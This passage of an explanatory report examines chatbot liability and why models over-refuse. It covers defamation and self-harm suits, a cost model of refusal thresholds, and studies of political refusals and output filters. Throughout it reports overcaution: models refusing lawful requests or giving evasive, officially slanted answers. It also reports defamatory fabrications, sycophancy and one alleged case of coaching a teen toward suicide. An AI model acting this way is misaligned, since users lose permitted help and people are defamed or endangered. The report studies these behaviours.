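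A Munich court did the same to Google on 28 May 2026. AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, had linked two publishing companies to fraud. After the companies sent Google a formal warning, a search in February 2026 still returned a similar answer, according to PPC Land. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this because the overview combined several sources into an independent answer and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. Google must stop making the claims or risk a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle.

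A business that uses a chatbot can also be liable. DLA Piper (2026) describes a German company whose chatbot falsely presented two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors, who ran the company, responsible regardless of the data used to train the chatbot. Such a business may prefer a model that declines to discuss its staff.

### Section 230 and generated text

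In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides. If a newspaper's website libels someone, the victim can sue the newspaper but not the search engine that links to it.

This protection may not cover a chatbot, because the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. A model composes its own sentences, so its developer is arguably at least partly responsible for them. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in a post that Spill reproduces, thinks that Google could be liable for its AI's statements even though it wouldn't be for its search results. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling that supports this view, in which a court denied the data broker LiveRamp immunity for dossiers on individuals because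 the company had helped to create them.

The best argument for immunity is that a model assembles its answers from other people's texts at a user's request. This is quite persuasive when a chatbot accurately quotes a false statement from a website, since a search engine does much the same, but much weaker when the model makes up a crime that appears in none of its sources. Most of the suits so far are about statements the model made up. In the Delaware case described below, Google didn't include Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissal.

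The protection also became less valuable in August 2026, when a federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* that the law's main benefit was to end bad cases before they became expensive.

### American defamation suits

No American plaintiff is known to have won a judgment against a developer for a chatbot's defamatory answer, but several cases are still going.

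| Case | Alleged false statement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | A radio host embezzled money | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta (Delaware) | An activist took part in the Capitol riot | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | The same activist committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
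| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota) | The state attorney general sued a solar company | No known ruling on the merits |
| Keene v. Google (Illinois) | A former FBI operative is serving a life sentence | Judge let part of it proceed in September 2026 |

Mark Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI for reasons that may not help other defendants. Only one journalist had seen ChatGPT's false answer about him, and he soon worked out that it was wrong. Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss and had never asked OpenAI for a correction. The judge also relied on ChatGPT's warnings that it makes mistakes, and found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent.

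Robby Starbuck, by contrast, had been complaining to Google since December 2023. American law requires a public figure to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Repeated complaints make it harder for a company to say it didn't know. Starbuck's suit lists 22 answers from August to October 2025. It also alleges that, according to Google's AI, 2,843,917 users received false information about him (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware Superior Court, 2026). That number deserves little trust, since chatbots can invent statistics as well as crimes. The judge let the case continue because Delaware only requires that success be conceivable at this stage, so the decision doesn't show that Starbuck will win. His suit against Meta ended in a settlement under which he advises the company on political bias in its AI.

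Wolf River may have a stronger case on damages. According to PPC Land, former customers told the company that they had cancelled contracts after reading on Google about a lawsuit that never existed. The company will probably also argue that it isn't a public figure and so has to prove only negligence.

Courts disagree about whether general warnings protect a company from liability. They helped OpenAI in Georgia, but the Munich court gave them no weight. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google has also relied on them in the Keene case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), James Keene says the false claims continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google about them. Once a person has complained, a general warning is a weak defense, and the company's safest response is to block answers about that person.

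### American suits over self-harm

The suits over suicide and self-harm mostly treat the chatbot as a defective product. This avoids some of the difficulties with Section 230, because the families object to how the company designed the chatbot, not only to particular sentences it wrote.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge allowed most of the family's claims to proceed in May 2025. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The company's two founders also remained defendants, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the case. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so a jury never decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

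The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that ChatGPT became his suicide coach. OpenAI answered that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death. A jury could take this number as evidence that the model had safeguards, or could accept the argument that a system which detected the danger so often should have ended the conversations.

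In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve such cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. No verdict is known in any of these cases.

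States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026 and eight others on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised its products as safe when they were harmful. They also object to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. A state can bring such a case without a bereaved family as plaintiff, and if it wins, the company may have to change its chatbot for everyone.

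### Can anyone sue over a refusal?

A user who sues over a chatbot's refusal has to show that the company had a duty to answer, and companies that offer general chatbots rarely have one. Suppose a chatbot won't discuss morphine doses with a cancer patient's daughter, although it legally could. She can ask a doctor or another chatbot, so she would struggle to prove a loss, and the terms of service almost certainly let the company decline requests.

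China's Interim Measures require providers to offer a stable and continuous service that people can use normally. A paying user might rely on this in a contract claim, but a few refusals hardly make a service unstable. The security assessment limits refusals more effectively, by allowing a model to refuse at most 5% of permitted questions, but a developer that exceeds this limit pays nothing to the users affected. The Interim Measures set no specific fine for excessive refusals.

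EU consumers have a somewhat better claim over refusals. Digital services, including many that consumers get in exchange for personal data, must match their description and be fit for their normal purpose. If a service falls short and the company doesn't fix it, a subscriber can demand a lower price or cancel. For a 20-euro subscription, a court might consider a reduction of a few euros a month fair. A consumer organisation could combine many such claims, but it would have to show that the refusals made the service defective, not just cautious. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a user's post, but a chatbot's refusal to write something is not a removal.

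American developers can also invoke the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in 1974 that Florida could not force a newspaper to print a politician's reply, and a developer would argue that a court can't force its model to express an opinion either. Section 230 protects services that restrict material in good faith because they find it objectionable, though it is unclear whether this covers a model's refusal to write something.

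In all three places, discrimination law could apply if a company refused service because of a user's race or sex. It would not help a user who gets the same refusal as everybody else.

Public officials are a more realistic threat. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general accused Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI of possible consumer deception after several chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Microsoft received a demand for documents even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents. Partisan refusals could also breach the neutrality rules for federal suppliers.

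Courts may even order a company to refuse service to a user. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had already suspended his account, and a judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A customer whom OpenAI suspended by mistake would have to rely mainly on the contract, while a victim of violence could claim damages for an injury or a death.

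### Does approval protect a developer?

Approval gives a developer some protection in China, but only as evidence. In the Hangzhou case, the court found that the provider had taken reasonable care partly because it had completed its filing, and also because of its safeguards and the ordinary nature of the service. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) similarly advises companies to keep records of their audits and training, because these can reduce liability when regulators investigate. It mentions Alien Chat in warning about services without a filing.

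A filing would probably help a provider less if the output were illegal. A model can pass the security assessment by refusing 95% of the test questions it should refuse, but the rules contain no exemption for illegal answers it still gives.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. But a developer that followed every rule can still be held liable. Compliance is a defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect, for example if a law had forced a chatbot to give the dangerous answer. Sending the AI Office a Model Report would not give a developer this defence.

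Certification by an outside assessor doesn't prevent legal claims either. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone even though a European assessor had certified its quality system. PIP's founder went to prison, and patients also sued the assessor. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national law decides whether such an assessor has to pay compensation. The risk of being sued may therefore give assessors of AI systems a reason to be strict.

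In the United States, whether federal approval protects a manufacturer from liability depends on the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked a patient's claim over a heart catheter because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device and Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court upheld an award to a musician who had lost an arm after an injection, although the agency had approved the drug's label. The drug statute had no similar bar on state requirements.

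No such clause applies to voluntary testing of AI models, and an executive order can't create one. OpenAI could show a jury that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for release, but that review was about national security, and jurors would learn little from it about how the model talks to a suicidal teenager.

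## Why does unequal liability lead to over-refusal?

A developer that faces heavy penalties for a forbidden answer and almost none for a wrongful refusal will make its model refuse whenever it is unclear whether an answer is allowed. Lawyers developed this reasoning for booksellers and websites, which distribute other people's words, but most of it also applies to a company whose model writes the words.

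### Collateral censorship

*Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) defines collateral censorship as a state pressuring one party to control what another says. Suppose a law fines an online forum for its users' libels. The forum loses little by banning a few of its thousands of users, but repeated fines for what strangers write could ruin it, so it deletes lawful posts as well as libels.

Any penalty for speech makes people careful, but Wu (2011) argues in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* that an intermediary has more reason to be careful than the author, because it gains less from the message and runs a greater risk. An employee who posts on a forum that her company is hiding a safety defect may want justice, revenge or a good reputation, and she knows what she saw. The forum earns a little advertising money, which it would earn without her post, and it can't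 easily check the facts. It will therefore delete an accusation that she would have risked making.

A chatbot's output has no separate author who could be silenced. Balkin sees no special problem when the speaker and the liable party belong to the same firm, as a reporter and a newspaper do, because the newspaper has an interest in defending its own articles. Wu would call a speaker's silence self-censorship, and would fix it by changing the law on the speech itself rather than granting immunity.

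But a developer's incentives are closer to the forum's than to the newspaper's. The user wants a particular answer, but hardly anyone at the company cares about one among millions. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, notes that publishers sometimes resist official pressure out of conviction, or because they can profit from covering what competitors have dropped. Publishers can also read each sentence before printing it, which developers can't do with their models' answers. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* argues that liability may therefore deter developers even more.

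Wu's test gives a mixed result for AI developers. It classes a company as an intermediary if the company lacks a speaker's incentives, which fits a developer, but as a speaker if the audience takes the words as the company's own, which is roughly how the German courts saw Grok and Google. The classification matters when a court decides on immunity, but it doesn't change a developer's incentive to refuse.

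Over-refusal by a model is also harder to notice. The author of a deleted post knows what it said and can publish it elsewhere, but a refused answer is never written, so the user has nothing to read or publish. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, add that researchers can find and count deleted posts, while only the user sees a refusal. A model's restrictions also apply to drafting, organising and translating, which platform moderators never affected.

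### The refusal threshold

A simple model makes the incentive precise. Let *q* be the chance that an authority judges an answer unlawful, *L* the penalty if it does, *B* the developer's gain from a lawful answer, and *R* the cost of a wrongful refusal, such as an annoyed customer. Answering is worth $(1-q)B - qL$ on average. Refusing is worth $-(1-q)R$, since the refusal is wrongful only if the answer would have been lawful. The developer does better by refusing when

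$$qL > (1-q)(B+R)$$

which means that *q* is above the threshold

$$q^* = \frac{B+R}{B+R+L}$$

If *B* + *R* is 1, the threshold falls quickly as the penalty rises.

| Penalty *L* | Refuse if the risk is above | Lawful answers given up per unlawful one avoided, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 9 | 10% | 9 |
| 99 | 1% | 99 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 999 |

Suppose 1,000 people ask about a politician's court case, and the developer expects 2% of the answers to be judged defamatory. Each of the other 980 answers is worth 1 to the developer in revenue and avoided complaints. If the penalty for each defamatory answer is 1, the developer expects to pay 20 in total, so it answers everyone. If the penalty is 99, it expects to pay 1,980, so it refuses all 1,000 requests, including the 980 it could lawfully have answered, even if it has no wish to protect the politician.

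Even an unlikely penalty can have this effect, because a single answer earns so little. Say a lawful answer is worth 0.1 yuan to a Chinese developer, counting the cost of refusing it, and one unlawful answer in a million leads to a fine of 10 million yuan. The average penalty is then 10 yuan per unlawful answer, so the developer does better to refuse when the chance that an answer is unlawful exceeds about 1%. I made up the probability of a fine and the value of an answer, but the threshold depends on the ratio of that value to the average penalty.

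### How vague rules raise the risk

*q* is the chance that an authority *judges* an answer unlawful, so it includes the authority's mistakes. Suppose a question has a 0.1% chance of producing a truly unlawful answer, and the developer refuses only when *q* is above 1%. The developer then lets the model answer. But if the rule is so vague that officials would also judge 2% of lawful answers unlawful, *q* rises to about 2.1% and the developer refuses, although the answer is the same. China's ban on harming the national image could easily have this effect, given how often the legal experts in Cui and colleagues' study disagreed with one another.

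Complaints also raise the risk. According to the R Street Institute, a platform can keep its legal protection under American copyright law only if it acts on accusations before any court has upheld them. A study that Wu cites found that more than 30% of these takedown notices raised substantive legal questions. A developer faces a similar choice when someone its chatbot has described sends a letter of complaint.

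Developers can refuse fewer lawful requests under the same penalty if they can better identify which requests are risky. If the developer in the court-case example can tell that 900 of the 1,000 requests carry almost no risk and the other 100 carry a 20% risk, it refuses only those 100. It then turns away 80 lawful requests instead of 980. But no classifier can reliably sort requests by a rule that officials interpret differently.

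A developer may also have less reason than the state to allow criticism of the government. Liu and colleagues draw on research showing that Chinese censors often leave such criticism online while removing posts that could help people organise. Rulers learn about local problems from the criticism. A developer gets no such benefit from letting its model criticise officials, so it may find refusing broadly easier than copying the censors' distinctions.

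### Competition, omissions and neutrality

Competition for users raises *B* and *R*, since a customer who gets a refusal may leave, but only strong competition can offset a large penalty. With *L* at 99, *B* + *R* would have to increase from 1 to 11 to raise the threshold from 1% to 10%. Wu doubts that markets can fully correct over-blocking, because users often lack real alternatives or don't know what they are missing. In China, users can easily switch chatbots, but the approved rivals have had to pass the same assessment.

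Courts could raise *R* by making developers pay for harm caused by their models' silence. Gringras, who ran IatroBench, a pre-registered study of AI models, argues that a company trying to avoid giving bad medical advice may create a new kind of liability, because its model may recognise a life-threatening condition and suppress the finding. The argument relies on an American doctrine that anyone who voluntarily undertakes to help must do so with reasonable care. Applying the doctrine could lead developers to make their models more forthcoming in emergencies, but it could also encourage them to block medical questions from the start so that they never undertake to help.

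Demands for neutrality limit the difference between two refusal rates, but not how high those rates are. A model that writes a speech for one party's candidate and refuses to write one for the other conflicts with the American purchasing rules. Its developer can fix this by allowing both speeches or refusing both, and a developer with a high *L* will be tempted to refuse both. Refusing both still carries some risk, as when Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Microsoft.

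### What China's 5% cap rewards

China addresses over-refusal directly with a cap on refusals. Regulators introduced it so that chatbots wouldn't evade all political topics, according to Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*. The main text of the national standard goes further, directing providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. But the assessment tests this instruction only through the cap.

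In the model, the cap adds a large penalty to *R*, but only for questions that an examiner might ask. A question about yesterday's protest is probably in nobody's question bank, so the cap leaves *R* unchanged for it. The cap has some influence beyond the bank, because a model trained to answer questions about the constitution will tend to answer similar ones. Even within the bank, the developer can use its permitted refusals on the riskiest questions, and the penalty for one more refusal is small until the total gets close to the limit.

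For specialised models, the rule partly reverses. Under SAC/TC260's standard, a chatbot for tax advice, for example, may leave Chinese history out of its bank of questions to answer, but should then cover it in its bank of questions to refuse.

The cap also counts only refusals, and the standard doesn't define "refusal". If a user asks what caused the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation campaign, a frank answer risks the penalty and a plain refusal counts towards the cap. The developer can avoid both by training the model to repeat the official account or to talk vaguely about agriculture. A strict examiner might count the vague answer as a refusal, but would have no reason to count the official account as one. The standard even requires developers to bring output closer to "mainstream perception". Its list of 31 risks includes uselessness only for sensitive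 services such as medicine and finance.

So the cap probably reduces refusals by more than it increases frank answers. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, from the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), describes Chinese chatbots' answers as closely resembling the official narrative, as one would expect from this incentive. This isn't proof, since training data full of state media could have the same result.

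### Where the model is too simple

In the model, every unlawful answer carries a separate risk of a penalty. Many authorities instead punish only a pattern of unlawful answers. If a regulator acts only when it finds, say, 100 unlawful answers in a year, the twentieth adds almost nothing to the developer's risk, while the hundredth can lead to a heavy penalty. The developer can then answer borderline requests as long as the total stays well below 100. China's general content test is somewhat similar because it allows up to 10% of outputs to be unacceptable.

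Authorities also forgive mistakes by careful companies, as the Hangzhou court did over the wrong university information. *L* then depends on the developer's safeguards as well as on the answer, so a company with good safeguards can risk answering more questions. But developers can also cite frequent refusals in court as evidence of care, so some might still refuse too much.

A company will, however, be more cautious than the formula implies if one scandal could shut it down or its managers could be fined personally, because the model assumes that a developer cares only about average costs.

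Under this model, a low threshold can still be best for society. Suppose a lawful answer is worth *S* to society and an unlawful one does harm *H*. The best threshold is then *S*/(*S* + *H*). If the question is about methods of suicide, *H* is enormous and even a 1% risk may be too high, so it is reasonable to refuse some lawful requests to prevent such harm. A low threshold is a problem when *L* is large and *H* is small, as with a rude but accurate answer about an official. Where victims can't sue and regulators don't act, *L* may be smaller than *H*, and the developer will refuse too little.

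### What the model predicts

| If liability drives refusals | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Models refuse more lawful requests after a penalty rises, mainly on the subjects it covers | No increase, or the same increase on unrelated subjects |
| Models often refuse lawful requests that resemble forbidden ones, especially under vague rules | Refusals stop close to the legal line |
| Models refuse a request more often when it concerns someone who can penalise the developer | Changing the name makes no difference |
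| Where refusals count against a developer, official or evasive answers replace them | Frank answers replace them |

The second prediction is the easiest to confirm and the least informative, because a model trained to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions will also refuse some harmless chemistry questions, even if its developer has never thought about liability. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) treats fear of liability as only one of several explanations for refusals, and argues that it doesn't explain why models claim to be *unable* to do things they can do.

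The third is harder to account for, but it also has more than one possible explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board found American models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict political speech. Their developers may fear penalties in those countries. The models may also have picked up the caution from their training data, since a study in *Nature* found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into that data and can influence answers about China.

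Researchers can also compare a regulated service with the same model hosted elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* put political questions to four Chinese chatbots, both on their Chinese platforms and on Hugging Face. If a chatbot refuses more often on its Chinese platform, the platform's filters are a likely reason. If it refuses equally often on both, liability could still be the cause, because refusals that the developer trained into the model would appear on both platforms.

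Liu and colleagues state that their comparison of Chinese and American models can't show that regulation causes the differences, because the models also differ in training data, architecture and the developers' other choices. Testing one developer's model before and after a change in the law, with nothing else altered, would be more convincing, but developers replace their models so often that this is rarely possible.

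## What do models refuse, and how much is due to regulation?

Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than American models do. Regulation is probably the main reason, but nobody has proved it, because Chinese developers also use different training data and serve different customers. American models also refuse some political requests, especially requests about countries that punish criticism, though fear of liability doesn't seem to explain much of this.

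### 145 questions about Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions to four Chinese and five American models. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole edition. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

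| Model | Year of test | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 2023 | 10% |
| Three GPT and two Llama 2 models (US) | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

An answer counted as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I don't know". This method misses long evasive answers and may count some honest admissions of ignorance as refusals, but its results matched those of other ways of judging refusals more than 90% of the time.

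When DeepSeek answered instead of refusing, its answer was completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. But the Chinese models BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely wrong only about 8% of the time, so the difference between the countries is much clearer for refusals than for errors.

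Pan and Xu then looked for explanations other than regulation. If Chinese-language training text caused the refusals, a Chinese model should answer much more freely in English. The Chinese models did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

They looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can look up on Baidu's censored search engine. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these. A model that was weak, or whose customers had no interest in politics, should have done badly on both sets. But censored training data could still explain the difference, because censors have removed the sensitive subjects from the Chinese internet.

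ChatGLM allows a rough comparison of Chinese models from before and after the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. The version tested came out before that date, and it refused least and wrote the longest answers of the four Chinese models. American models released before and after the date hardly differed. This is what one would expect if the Measures increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins may explain its openness. China's older censorship laws also already applied to ChatGLM's developer. DeepSeek refused much less in 2025 than BaiChuan had in 2023, so refusals didn't simply keep rising once the Measures were in force.

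### Changing only the place name

Liu and colleagues avoided many of these problems by comparing each model with itself. They wrote requests from an "ordinary citizen" about 18 policies, such as minimum wages and voter identification, and changed only the cities and the government named. A model might get the same request for help with a protest in Zhengzhou and Qingdao, in Lisbon and Porto, and in two invented towns. Every request was lawful and peaceful.

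| Models, asked in English | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% refused | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% refused | 0% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi, for example, provided a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

A model's general caution can't explain this difference, because the requests were otherwise identical. But because the foreign cities were all in democracies, the experiment can't show whether the model refuses because a request might offend its developer's government or because helping could get the user arrested. Adding Russian or Saudi cities would have helped, since a Chinese developer has less reason to protect those governments.

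Half of the requests asked for help organising other people, for instance for a strike or boycott, and the other half for help with a solo task such as writing an opinion piece. Liu and colleagues also varied whether the user supported or opposed the government. The Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over all the places, were as follows.

| | Opinion | Organising |
|---|---|---|
| User supports the government | 24% | 54% |
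| User opposes the government | 42% | 66% |

Asking the models to help organise people raised refusals more than opposing a government policy did. The models refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people in favour of such a policy. For non-political activities, such as a book drive for a library, organising raised refusals by only 8 percentage points. This pattern resembles how Chinese censors treat social media.

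Yet the models also refused 42% of requests for plain criticism, which censors often tolerate. That figure includes requests to criticize foreign and invented governments, so the refusal rate for criticism of China alone is probably higher.

The models could generally tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests, three of the four Chinese models recognised 95% of the opinion requests as involving no mobilisation. ByteDance's Doubao refused even to classify most of the requests about organising in China. So the broad refusals don't come from misunderstanding the requests. They are consistent with a developer setting a low threshold for refusing, though clumsy safety training could have the same result.

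When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising still raised the Chinese models' refusals by almost 30 points. But the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign democracies shrank from 62 points to about 18. One reason is that 23% of the answers in Chinese were so heavily qualified or evasive that they gave little of the help requested, compared with 2% in English. Counting only open refusals therefore overstates how helpful the models were in Chinese. If these evasive answers are counted as refusals too, the gap is 32 points.

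Liu and colleagues also ran a broader but inconclusive comparison. They matched 58 harmful political requests, such as for help rigging an election, with 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18 points larger for the political requests. But 17 of the 70 possible ways to split the eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least that large, so the result could easily be chance. The difference disappears without GPT-4o and Gemini.

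This doesn't contradict the place-name experiment. Most developers anywhere would want their model to refuse to help rig an election, so testing many more models on such requests would still show little about the effect of Chinese rules.

Refusals also offer limited protection, since rewording often gets around them and the models that refuse most aren't the hardest to get around.

### Filters outside the model

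Chinese chatbot websites also use filters separate from the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues found such filters in five services (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). In March 2025 they asked each service 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated the test five times. They compared the data that the server sent to their browser with the text that appeared on the screen.

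| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 |
| Kimi | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 88 |
| Qwen | 62 |
| Doubao | 14 |

All five services could block a question before the model answered it, or block the answer as it arrived. Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek could also stop after searching the web. When asked in one test who the leader of China was, Alibaba's Qwen correctly named Xi Jinping. The server sent that answer to the browser, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content.

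Most services' question filters blocked the same questions in all five runs. The answer filters were much less consistent. Of the 349 questions they affected, they blocked the answers to only 29 every time. A model words its answer differently on each run, so a forbidden name may appear in one answer and not in the next.

Doubao may still avoid political topics despite its low count, because Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks by outside filters, and a service whose model already refuses needs those filters less. Every measurement here may similarly miss some refusals or blocks. Pan and Xu, for example, tested models through programming interfaces, so they may have missed blocks that ordinary users would see on a website.

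The language of the question made little difference for most services. DeepSeek blocked 28 questions in English and 30 in simplified Chinese. The services also behaved much the same when the researchers connected from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so foreign users of these websites encounter the filters too.

### Do American and European models refuse out of fear of liability?

The best comparable evidence on American models comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models, mostly American but including DeepSeek's, to write protest flyers and poems criticising the governments and leaders of ten countries. It chose five of the countries (China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia) because they enforce laws against criticising the authorities, according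 to its *An Export We Don't Want*. The other five, including the United States, Britain and Japan, were freer. The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the freer ones.

The Board sent its requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applies, so the criticism the models declined to help with was legal for the user.

Refusal rates differ greatly between models, which these averages don't show. In an article for Fortune, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, all five against the Saudi crown prince and all five against the king of Thailand. It wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five flyers against Xi and all five against the king of Cambodia, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash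 refused none of the Board's requests for critical material.

Liability doesn't explain this pattern well. Google faces much the same legal risk with both of its models, so the difference between them must have another cause. An American company also has little to fear from a Cambodian court, while the US government can cancel its contracts or delay its next release. If developers trained their models to avoid offending those who could hurt them most, Trump should have been among the leaders the models were least willing to criticise.

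The Board warns that models' explanations don't reliably describe why they refused, and it could not determine the cause itself. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the king. Other models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders and then criticised Trump. A plausible guess is that the training data contained many statements that criticising the rulers the models refused to criticise is illegal or dangerous, and that safety training taught the models to avoid illegal and dangerous things.

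Liability more plausibly explains refusals about private individuals. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented an accusation of sexual harassment. OpenAI said that one other name had been blocked by mistake but did not explain each of the others. Avoiding further complaints seems the most likely motive, but these are only a handful of names, and nobody has measured how often models refuse for this reason.

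There is very little evidence on European models. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, but only one, the French Mixtral, was European. They started with 3,600 prompts based on censored tweets and on questions that are sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries. They then replaced each prompt with a bland question about whether the model could answer questions on that topic, and counted a refusal to answer it as censorship.

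Most of the seven models refused at least some of the bland questions, so the topic triggered those refusals, not a harmful request. But "censorship" is too strong a word, since safety training alone can have the same effect.

### Regulation, safety training or censored data?

The filters are the strongest evidence that regulation causes some refusals. Safety training and training data affect what a model writes, but to delete a correct answer after the model has written it, a company has to build a separate filter. China's security assessment calls for a keyword list. Pan and Xu also cite the Cyberspace Administration of China's account of its 2025 enforcement campaign, which reports that companies such as 360 got better at blocking politically sensitive content. Companies may block more than officials ask for, so a blocked question doesn't necessarily correspond to a rule.

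The American models give a rough idea of how many refusals safety training could explain. Judging by the refusal rates in Liu and colleagues' experiment, these models refused about 45% of the requests to organise something in Chinese cities and almost none of the requests to write an opinion piece about China. American developers don't need Chinese approval, and China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023, so concern for the user's safety is a more likely reason for the refusals than Chinese regulation. Organising a protest in China can be dangerous.

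Naming China raised the American models' refusal rate by 23 points and the Chinese models' by 62. If safety training had the same effect in both countries, it would account for 23 of the 62 points, and the other 39 would come from other differences between the two groups, including regulation. This estimate is crude because Chinese developers may train their models for safety differently. But the result for opinion pieces doesn't depend on it. American models almost never refused to write them, while Chinese models refused about a third, so ordinary safety training is a poor explanation for that gap.

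Censored training data is harder to assess. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public collection of training text shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of this material.

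Waight and colleagues further trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on articles scripted by the state. They chose a model that had been trained on little Chinese text. After 6,400 articles, the retrained model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80% of the time. After 64,000, its answer to whether China was an autocracy had changed from yes to no. Other state-controlled news on similar events had a weaker effect, so the scripted wording itself seems to matter.

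The same influence seems to reach commercial American models. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as expected by chance.

This is good evidence that state media can slant a model's answers, but the experiments didn't test whether it makes models refuse. News articles rarely contain phrases like "I cannot answer that", so a model is unlikely to learn refusals from them directly. Censorship could still leave a model without information about events that Chinese websites don't mention, and Pan and Xu's method may count some of the resulting answers as refusals. But that wouldn't explain why Chinese models still refuse in English, where information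 about those events is plentiful.

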